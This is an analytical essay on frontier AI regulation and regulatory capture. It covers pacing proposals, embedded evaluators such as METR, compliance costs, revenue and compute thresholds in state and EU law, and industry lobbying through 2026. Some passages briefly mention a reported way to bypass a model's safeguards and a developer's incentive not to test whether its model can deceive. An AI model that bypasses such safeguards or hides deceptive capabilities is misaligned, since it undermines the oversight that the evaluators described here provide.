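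Karpf asks who should set the pace, which remains a problem even if Anthropic is entirely sincere. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, raises the same problem from the opposite side to Sacks, warning that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. Amodei agrees that society must have a say and argues that pacing would leave more time for public debate. But under his September plan, companies would work out the limits and governments would enable them to do so. The November plan answers Karpf better, because legislators would write the rules and a government could block training. Anthropic's lobbying could influence that law too, but legislators can amend or reject a draft, and voters can remove the legislators. Trump has so far preferred to let companies police themselves, which leaves them to set the pace.

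Mowshowitz thinks the plan requires too little. Lifland agrees and goes much further, wanting development to stop. Some arithmetic supports their complaint. Suppose a company builds a much stronger model every four months, and the wait delays each one by its full 60 to 90 days. The interval would grow to six or seven months. After a year the company would be four or five months behind its original pace, and gaining a full extra year for safety work would take between 28 and 36 months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but fears a far more dangerous swarm within 12 months. The real gain could also be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Amodei would presumably reply that the wait is only one part of the plan, and that a government able to block risky training could impose a longer delay when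 a model failed its tests.

Sacks and Mowshowitz could both be right. A law might do too little to prevent a catastrophe and still be expensive enough to hurt smaller companies.

### What embedded evaluators can check

Axios has reported a general lack of trust in the companies that want to slow down, and the companies also have reason to distrust each other. If one developer slows down and another secretly continues, the honest one loses its position without making the public safer. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making commitments verifiable. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. An outside tester who receives only a finished model can't tell whether the company used an earlier version to build it. Someone with an employee's access might find out from internal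 records and conversations.

Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

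Companies have legitimate reasons to redact reports, since they have trade secrets to protect and some details of a model's weaknesses would help attackers. But readers can't judge whether a redacted passage mattered. Limits on what an evaluator can examine may be a more serious problem, because the evaluator may never see the project that breaks a commitment. Late reports are especially harmful when the agreement limits the speed of development. If a developer ignored a 60-day wait and the report appeared three months later, the stronger model would already have helped to build its successor.

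Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors act for a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR is a non-profit that works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. It can publish findings but cannot stop a training run. An evaluator who depends on a company for access may also hesitate to criticise it, as in the economists' models of capture in which a firm rewards the regulator's silence. Public money and a legal right of entry would reduce that dependence, and the November plan would at least legally require embedded evaluators.

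Because METR is present in both companies, it can compare their practices without either having to show its secrets to the other. If its findings also triggered pauses, METR would become the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, with the antitrust risk that brings. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic already includes METR.

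Even complete access to these two companies would not verify an industry-wide slowdown. Google, Meta and xAI promised in the White House Accord to use an outside auditor, but the auditor would check whether a company's controls work, not how fast the company is advancing. Chinese developers have made no such promise. Anthropic's condition for pausing was that other developers near the frontier also pause verifiably, which can't be met as long as evaluators lack access to those developers.

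## Compliance costs, licences and size thresholds

Much of the cost of resident evaluators, audits and risk reports doesn't depend on the size of the company. A small developer needs nearly as many lawyers and engineers to write a safety plan as a large one does. A fixed cost takes a smaller share of revenue as a company grows, so a safety rule can favour incumbents even if nobody designed it to.

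Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. The table shows the share of revenue this takes from three imaginary companies, with and without an exemption for small ones.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Everyone complies | Companies below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| Company just above the threshold | $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| Frontier developer | $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

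Without an exemption, the start-up would probably close or sell itself to a larger company, while the expense would barely affect the frontier developer. The developer would pay more in practice because it has more models to test, but even ten times the cost would be only 0.1 percent of its revenue. Measuring cost against revenue does exaggerate the burden on start-ups that have raised a lot of money but sold nothing. For a company with $2 billion from investors and no revenue, $5 million is 0.25 percent of its funds.

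An exemption gives the start-up a cost advantage over the frontier developer, the reverse of what Salop and Scheffman described. The heaviest proportional burden then falls on the company just above the threshold, at 100 times the leader's. That company may also be the closest to challenging the leaders. An exemption can therefore protect the smallest developers while leaving second-tier developers at a disadvantage.

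A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. If the company in the example keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs $25 million in new sales to recover the $5 million, so it gains nothing by growing unless it can get past $525 million. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) documented this behaviour in France, where several labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees and unusually many firms stop just short of 50. AI companies have less reason to hold back because they grow so fast. One that doubles its revenue every year would go from $500 million to $525 million in less than four weeks. But if compliance cost $50 million, the company would have to get past $750 million before it gained from growing.

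It's easier to stay below a compute threshold, because the developer chooses the size of its training runs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting costs and compute in ways that companies can't easily game. One aim is to avoid discouraging safety work, which could happen if, for example, compute spent on making a model safer pushed it over the limit.

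### Disclosure, audits and licences

A duty to disclose is the lowest barrier, since a company can write its documents while it prepares a release. The State of California's *SB 53* (2025) lets a developer publish the required report with the model, and accepts the technical documentation that developers often publish anyway. According to the law's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks as standard practice. They had therefore done much of the work before the law passed that a newly covered company has to do from scratch.

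Audits require outside auditors, and competent ones are scarce. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 delayed compulsory audits until 2030 so that an auditing industry could develop, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law has no audit requirement. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly audits from 2028, and a company that comes under the law later has 90 days before the requirement applies. That could be very little time if the leading companies had already booked the few good auditors. However, the audit checks compliance and doesn't delay a model's release.

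Licensing does delay a release, because it forbids an activity until a regulator approves it. For a start-up that spends $10 million a month and has one finished model, a six-month review costs $60 million before the first sale, 12 times the compliance cost in the example above. An incumbent also has to wait, but it can keep selling its previous model. The regulator may also refuse. If approval is required before release, investors risk funding a model that costs $100 million to train and might never earn anything. If it is required before training, a newcomer can't build the model it needs to persuade investors until the regulator approves.

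A licence is the strongest of these barriers and the closest to Stigler's control over entry. Applicants have to produce the documents and tests that the milder rules require, and they also face delay and the risk of refusal. The decision depends partly on an official's judgement, which favours companies that know the officials.

The Illinois law and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* create registers that resemble licensing schemes. Under both, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. Neither law lets officials reject a complete and truthful statement, and the penalty for not filing is up to $1,000 a day. The fee could matter more to a mid-sized company than to a larger one, because both laws make developers pay "pro rata" shares of the administrative cost without specifying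 what the shares are proportional to. If five developers split $10 million equally, each pays $2 million, which is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.004 percent for one with $50 billion. If they split it by revenue, each pays the same percentage of its revenue.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act comes closer to licensing. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the bill would give the government access to a frontier model before release, but developers wouldn't need its approval or have to fix any problems it found.

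The United States has had something like licensing without a licensing law. In June 2026 the government objected to a way to bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5, and models from the company went offline. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and argued that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". In August Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". The Fable 5 dispute hurt a leading developer, which counts against the theory that approval always protects incumbents. But unwritten criteria are probably hardest on a small company, which can't read the rules in advance and may not have anyone in Washington to ask.

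A licence may also fail to improve safety. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), by Neel Guha and co-authors, examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It warned that a rule may fail to address the harm that inspired it, or may address it at the expense of something else the public values, such as competition. A licensing regulator needs a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones, and the government had neither an agreed test nor enough experts to apply one. If the test doesn't measure danger, the licence keeps competitors out without improving safety. The paper was more favourable to adverse-event reporting and to outside audits under government oversight, which let officials learn about the risks without approving each model.

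American states have since mostly taken the approach that Guha and co-authors preferred. All three state laws require incident reports, and Illinois also requires audits. Tests have improved too, at least for hacking, where AISI can now compare models on simulated networks. But the dispute over Fable 5 suggests that the government and a leading developer still didn't agree in 2026 on what should make a model fail.

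In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives a similar reason why Anthropic backed transparency laws rather than stricter ones until early 2026. He writes that nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and a government that can block or reverse a release.

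A framework that Anthropic (2026) published that June lists several ways to limit the blocking power. An agency might have to go to court, for instance, or might be allowed to act only on specified violations, such as an outside evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. This plan is weaker than a licence because a company could release its model once it had done the required tests, whereas under a licence it must wait if the regulator does nothing. The company would still need a qualified evaluator, and a shortage of evaluators could delay a newcomer almost as much as a slow licensing office.

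### What data-protection law did to small firms

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, too recently for anyone to measure its impact on competition. The best evidence of how compliance costs affect large and small technology firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how more than 27,000 leading websites used outside suppliers for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated, largely because companies owned by Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. By the end of 2018 the drop in use and the rise in concentration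 had disappeared in the market as a whole, but not in advertising, which regulators had examined most closely.

Rebecca Janssen and co-authors found larger effects among phone apps, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their model of the market implies that in the long run, users lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy. Many of the apps that left had few users, so most of the estimated loss comes from good apps that nobody created. The estimate relies on comparing the store before and after the law, because there was no similar store unaffected by the law.

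These studies are weak evidence about AI laws with size thresholds. The GDPR applies to businesses of nearly every size, so it corresponds to the column of the first table in which everyone complies. App developers were often individuals for whom a few days of legal work was a serious expense, whereas a company that trains frontier models already has lawyers. The finding about suppliers may apply better to AI. Websites seem to have dropped small suppliers partly because a large one looked like a safer partner, and a business choosing an AI model could favour a large developer for the same reason.

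The European Commission estimated the cost of its AI Act before proposing it in 2021. For a "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, such as software that screens job applicants, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and checking that compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. A study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The set-up cost alone would be 19 to 33 percent of a year's revenue for a company that earns €1 million, and less than 0.1 percent for one that earns €500 million.

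The Commission's estimates illustrate the fixed-cost mechanism, but they were made before legislators settled the final text, and they cover particular uses of AI, not the training of general models. They don't show what a frontier developer pays under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models.

### Who is covered

The three state laws define a frontier model identically, as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model is a large frontier developer if it and the companies under common control with it had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has trained a frontier model can therefore count as large because of its parent company's revenue.

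| Rule | Training compute | Company size | Main duty at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | The same, plus filing and a fee |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million | The same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
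| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models, in force | More than 10²⁵ | None | Test models and reduce serious risks |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | More than 10²⁵ | AI revenue over $500 million, or over $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development | Outside evaluation, with a possible block on release |
| FRONTIER Act, federal bill, "large" developers | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework and yearly audit |
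| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Assessment by a licensed verifier as well |

Developers above 10²⁶ operations but below $500 million in revenue have lighter duties under the state laws. They must report serious safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and languages. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and California and Illinois also forbid them to retaliate against whistleblowers. All three laws apply their main civil penalties only to large developers, so smaller ones face little penalty for breaching these duties.

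Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that a company that only uses, hosts or builds on other companies' models isn't a frontier developer in New York. The New York law also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

The three laws are similar enough that a developer can use much the same documents for all of them, which keeps the fixed cost down. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. They also apply to developers abroad, since according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, they cover any developer whose models people in those states can use.

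The EU's threshold for models with "systemic risk" is a tenth of California's, as DLA Piper (2025) points out, and it has no revenue test. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries such a risk, though the developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate smaller models. Lighter duties, such as documentation and a summary of the training data, apply to general-purpose models from roughly 10²³ operations, according to the Commission's guidelines. Because the Act's maximum fine is never below €15 million, a company with an annual turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30 percent of it. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, but that maximum could still worry investors.

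American fines have a milder version of the same flaw. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in all three states, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion in revenue. Anthropic's framework recommends penalties that grow with worldwide revenue, which would cost Anthropic more than its smaller rivals.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, divides developers into two size classes. A company above the lower limit needs a framework and an audit, but it doesn't need an assessment by a licensed verifier until it is much larger. Splitting the requirements this way gives a company less reason to stay below either limit. Like Anthropic's proposal, the bill counts spending as well as revenue. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, for example, have raised billions of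 dollars but have little revenue. The states would exempt such a company from their main duties even if it trained one of the most capable models in the world, but a spending test could cover it.

### Do thresholds answer the critics?

Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that a licensing requirement for AI would crush innovation, and accused some large companies of stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made a similar accusation in June 2023 in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He applied Yandle's idea of bootleggers and Baptists to AI, and said the bootleggers were executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel protected from start-ups and open-source software. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so it also has a commercial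 interest in how AI is regulated.

Ng and Andreessen's argument is sound for licences that apply to companies of any size. But none of the three state laws requires a licence, and their main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, which people don't usually call start-ups.

Supporters of safety rules also reply that testing costs little compared with training, so a company that can afford to train a frontier system can afford to test it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and count only five to ten American companies that produce them. Spending $5 million on compliance would add 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run and half a percent to the cost of a $1 billion one.

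This reply depends on how high the compute threshold is. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, and one of 10²⁵, the European threshold, costs about $14 million. The same $5 million would add more than a third to the cost of a final training run at the European threshold, though it would be a smaller share of the developer's whole budget, which also covers staff and failed experiments. The critics still have a better case against the EU's rules for general-purpose models than against the American laws, because the EU's compute threshold is lower and its rules have no exemption by revenue.

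Compute thresholds were attractive partly because they let regulators focus on the big companies best able to bear the burden (Caputo 2025). But a fixed threshold reaches smaller firms in time, as Ball warned. Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those models will probably come from outside the few companies that build them now, and the revenue test would then be nearly the only protection small firms had.

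Critics respond that legislators can lower a threshold once the law exists. New York recently changed its threshold, but the change mostly favoured companies with low revenue. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and $100 million in total. The amended version replaced this with the $500 million revenue test, which spares companies that spend heavily before they earn much.

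The laws differ in who may change them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's regulator can consider additional reporting duties on its own, so a company's costs could rise even if the threshold did not change. The European Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, which should reassure a company worried about gradual expansion. Congress could still lower them with a new law.

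Over time, size thresholds face pressure to fall, for reasons unrelated to capture. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. Anthropic's framework likewise says that dangerous models may need less compute in future, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. If a company with 20 employees can build a model that helps people make biological weapons, an exemption for small companies is hard to defend. Regulators would then have to choose between burdening small developers and exempting some dangerous models.

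The other reply is that compliance costs reach exempt companies through contracts. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, a law firm's note to clients, says that SB 315 binds only a few very large developers but will change contracts with suppliers and the checks that businesses make before buying. A large developer that has 72 hours to report an incident may require companies that build on its model to alert it within a day. A bank that gets an audit report from one AI supplier may ask all its other AI suppliers for one, including start-ups that aren't legally required to have one.

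The GDPR evidence makes this plausible, since websites changed suppliers on their own initiative and the small suppliers lost. Nobody has yet measured it for AI. Some of the effect could also help small companies, because a start-up that builds on a leading developer's model will receive published test results that it could not have afforded to produce. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that RAISE and SB 53 put duties only on developers, whereas California's failed SB 1047 would also have bound providers of computing power and auditors. The remaining costs for exempt companies come mostly from questionnaires and contract terms, which are much cheaper than an audit. Legislators could reduce these costs further with a standard form that any small supplier may use.

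### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the compute threshold and regulate the company. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration. Regulation could then cover anything the company does, including how it guards its technical secrets and whether it screens employees who could sabotage its safety systems.

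Their case against compute thresholds starts with OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to have covered it. Compute is also hard to count. A developer may generate artificial training data with another model, restart a failed run, or use a regulated model to design a better unregulated one, and a law has to specify how much of that work counts. If states set different rules, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in another. Companies would have a reason to keep each model just under the limit, and regulators would spend their time checking compute calculations.

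Ball and Ramakrishnan think a threshold based on dangerous behaviour would have a worse flaw. If a law applied only once a developer found that its model could deceive people, for example, the developer would have good reason not to check whether it could.

Spending is easier to verify and changes less from year to year. A high spending threshold would also exempt start-ups, which Ball and Ramakrishnan expect to reduce the pressure toward market concentration. They compare AI with banking, where a change in a firm's practices can make a safe product risky overnight and where many rules depend on the size of the institution. Drugs are regulated product by product, but unlike AI models, which developers alter constantly, a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

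Companies might divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such a division would be easy to spot. The three state laws already count affiliates together. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that, beyond a large effort to protect critical infrastructure, they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers far below the threshold. They also admit that strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

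Judged by the evidence on costs, their proposal is the hardest of these rules to describe as protection for incumbents, because the direct costs fall on companies that spend more than $1 billion a year and would give exempt rivals a small advantage. The proposal could still lead to capture in another way. A regulator that deals with five to ten companies year after year will come to depend on them for information and perhaps for its officials' next jobs. This would be more likely to make supervision of the largest developers lenient, and the public less safe, than to shut anyone out of the market.

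Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open what covered companies would have to do. The options they give range from publishing information to the kind of operating licences and constant inspection that nuclear power plants face. Publishing information would cost a company that crossed $1 billion a few million dollars more, while needing a licence might force it to stop and wait for permission just as it became able to compete with the leaders.

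## What AI companies have asked of governments

A company that wanted safety rules to shut out smaller rivals would ask for licensing, audits and thresholds low enough to cover those rivals. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023 and later argued against it. Anthropic has supported stricter rules with exemptions for small companies. Most other lobbying by large AI companies has been for weaker rules or none.

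### Expert interviews and public comments

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and think tanks. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They gave each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

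| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding laboratories that can't afford enough computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of a model's training data |
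| Status | 7 | Benefiting from politicians' wish to be close to a famous executive |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One said developers weren't yet trying to protect their markets through regulation because they had barely begun to make money. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that competitors have to spend money to match them. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

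The interviews can show how many experts thought a channel was important, but not how much influence companies had through it. A rare channel may have more effect than a common one. Wei and his co-authors did not choose the experts at random, and their list may have prompted some of the answers. At the time, the EU had not yet adopted its AI Act and no American state had a law on frontier models, so the experts were partly describing what they feared. They also disagreed about what the public interest required. They named 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews.

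Public comments are easier to study. When an American agency proposes a rule, anyone can comment, and the agency must consider the comments before it decides. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests a theory of "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators by supplying large amounts of technical material. The study used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

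The comments gave the theory little support. Relative to the length of their comments, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Many commenters cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 made 55 percent of those citations, and more of the 38 were civil society groups than businesses.

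Tran and colleagues did not measure whether agencies took anyone's advice, and earlier research on federal rulemaking found that businesses have disproportionate influence over final rules. A company that can meet officials privately has less need to cite sources. Companies also make their case through trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. A congressional staffer told Wei that these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company can therefore publicly support regulation while funding an association that opposes it.

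### OpenAI's licence and the EU's AI Act

Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 is the best evidence that a leading company wanted a barrier to entry. Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency that would grant and revoke licences for AI development above a certain level of capability, along with safety standards and independent audits. He added that the rules shouldn't hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same hearing that governments should regulate particular uses of AI and did not need a new agency.

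Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside them, also wanted an agency but warned the senators about capture. He worried that Congress would appear to act but nothing would really change, except that the burden would keep out "the little players".

A month later Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. In a paper sent to European officials in September 2022, the company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk by default, a category that carries heavy legal obligations. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify them as high-risk.

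These two positions are compatible, since a company could sincerely want strict rules for future systems and light ones for GPT-3. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before the testimony, about a much weaker model than those Altman wanted to license. His later conduct is harder to explain this way. In May 2023 he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he withdrew the remark within days. Two years later he told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies release powerful models, which meant he had given up the central part of his own proposal. Congress had never adopted it.

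Other companies besides OpenAI also lobbied in Brussels. Two of Wei's interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the French developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision exempting it from parts of the Act. Another interviewee described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. A higher threshold would have helped challengers such as Mistral at least as much as the leaders.

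### California's two bills

In 2024 companies had to take a position on a specific and costly bill, Senate Bill 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and submit to audits. The bill was milder than the licence Altman had proposed, because developers would not have needed an official to approve their models.

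OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, says much of the industry fought even a narrow bill "with all their might". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, although it would have applied to his company xAI.

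Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators removed a proposed new regulator and most of the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted. Dario Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not formally endorse it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to the threshold that protected small developers. Covering only the largest and most expensive models, he argued, could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered whether a system was used in risky settings. It isn't clear from his veto message how much the companies' lobbying influenced him.

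OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted California to reject the bill, which is poor evidence that they wanted to burden start-ups. A leading company with that aim could have asked legislators to lower the threshold instead.

Newsom signed the second bill, the disclosure law SB 53, in September 2025. Anthropic was the only major AI company that publicly supported it, while OpenAI said only afterwards that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Another Decoder article mentions reports that OpenAI had used legal threats to pressure the bill's supporters. One supporter, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, said that OpenAI had subpoenaed his messages about SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was investigating whether Musk, who was suing the company, had funded its critics.

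SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, because the company already published a safety framework. Its support for the law therefore fits the strategy the former staffer described to Wei. But most of its large competitors had frameworks too, so Anthropic gained little advantage over them. Because the law required so little of Anthropic, its support is also only weak evidence of sincerity.

### Federal preemption of state laws

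In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration for federal preemption of state AI rules, meaning a national law that would stop states from making their own. OpenAI suggested replacing state rules with a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. That May, Republicans tried to add a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a budget bill. The attempt failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew her support, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

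Anthropic opposed the ban because it offered no federal rules to replace the state ones, though the company says it would prefer a single national standard. Replacing fifty sets of rules with one could save small developers a good deal of money. A ban without federal rules would also save them money, but it would leave the public with almost no protection specific to frontier AI.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so in the spring of 2026 administration officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop safety and transparency bills, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Illinois still passed its audit law that July.

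The administration had meanwhile begun to change its mind about safety testing. Anthropic's model Mythos was so good at finding ways to attack computer systems that officials considered it a national security risk. By May 2026 they were discussing formal reviews of new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had promised the government early access to theirs. Platformer notes that critics feared officials would use such reviews to censor models or extract favours from companies. These plans came closer to licensing than anything since Altman's testimony, and by Platformer's account they began because a model alarmed officials, not because a company asked for them.

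| Company | Proposal | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal licensing, 2023 | Proposed it, then opposed compulsory approval in 2025 | Congress did not create the agency |
| OpenAI | EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Opposed treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models |
| Mistral | EU AI Act, 2023 | Wanted an exemption | Open-source models escape some duties unless they pose "systemic risk" |
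| OpenAI, Google, Meta | SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it | Newsom vetoed it |
| Anthropic | SB 1047, 2024 | Asked for a weaker version, then gave it qualified approval | Legislators weakened the bill before the veto |
| OpenAI, Google | Federal preemption, 2025 | Asked for it | The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state rules |
| Anthropic | SB 53, 2025 | Supported it | Newsom signed it |
| Anthropic | Federal power to block unsafe models, 2026 | Proposed it | Congress has not enacted it |

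The companies have had the most success in weakening or stopping rules. None of these cases produced a rule that mainly burdened small developers. That may be partly because little legislation has passed. A federal licence might have mainly burdened small developers if Congress had adopted one.

### Spending on the 2026 elections

AI investors and executives have also tried to influence who writes the laws. Their largest organisation is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It favours rapid AI development and lighter regulation. Its donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported the committee's claim that its network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen,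 Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in federal filings. The $125 million includes money raised by affiliated non-profit groups.

WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported that Anthropic funded part of the opposition in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". The same group received another $30 million from undisclosed sources, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a website that tracks the money. The website also lists two Meta committees that had not yet spent their combined $65 million.

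By late June, groups that wanted lighter regulation had spent $22 million and groups that wanted more safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, according to Fortune (2026). The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and lost his race. The primary figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept.

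Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on those races and still had $34 million in cash. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links the change in tactics to a backlash from voters of both parties.

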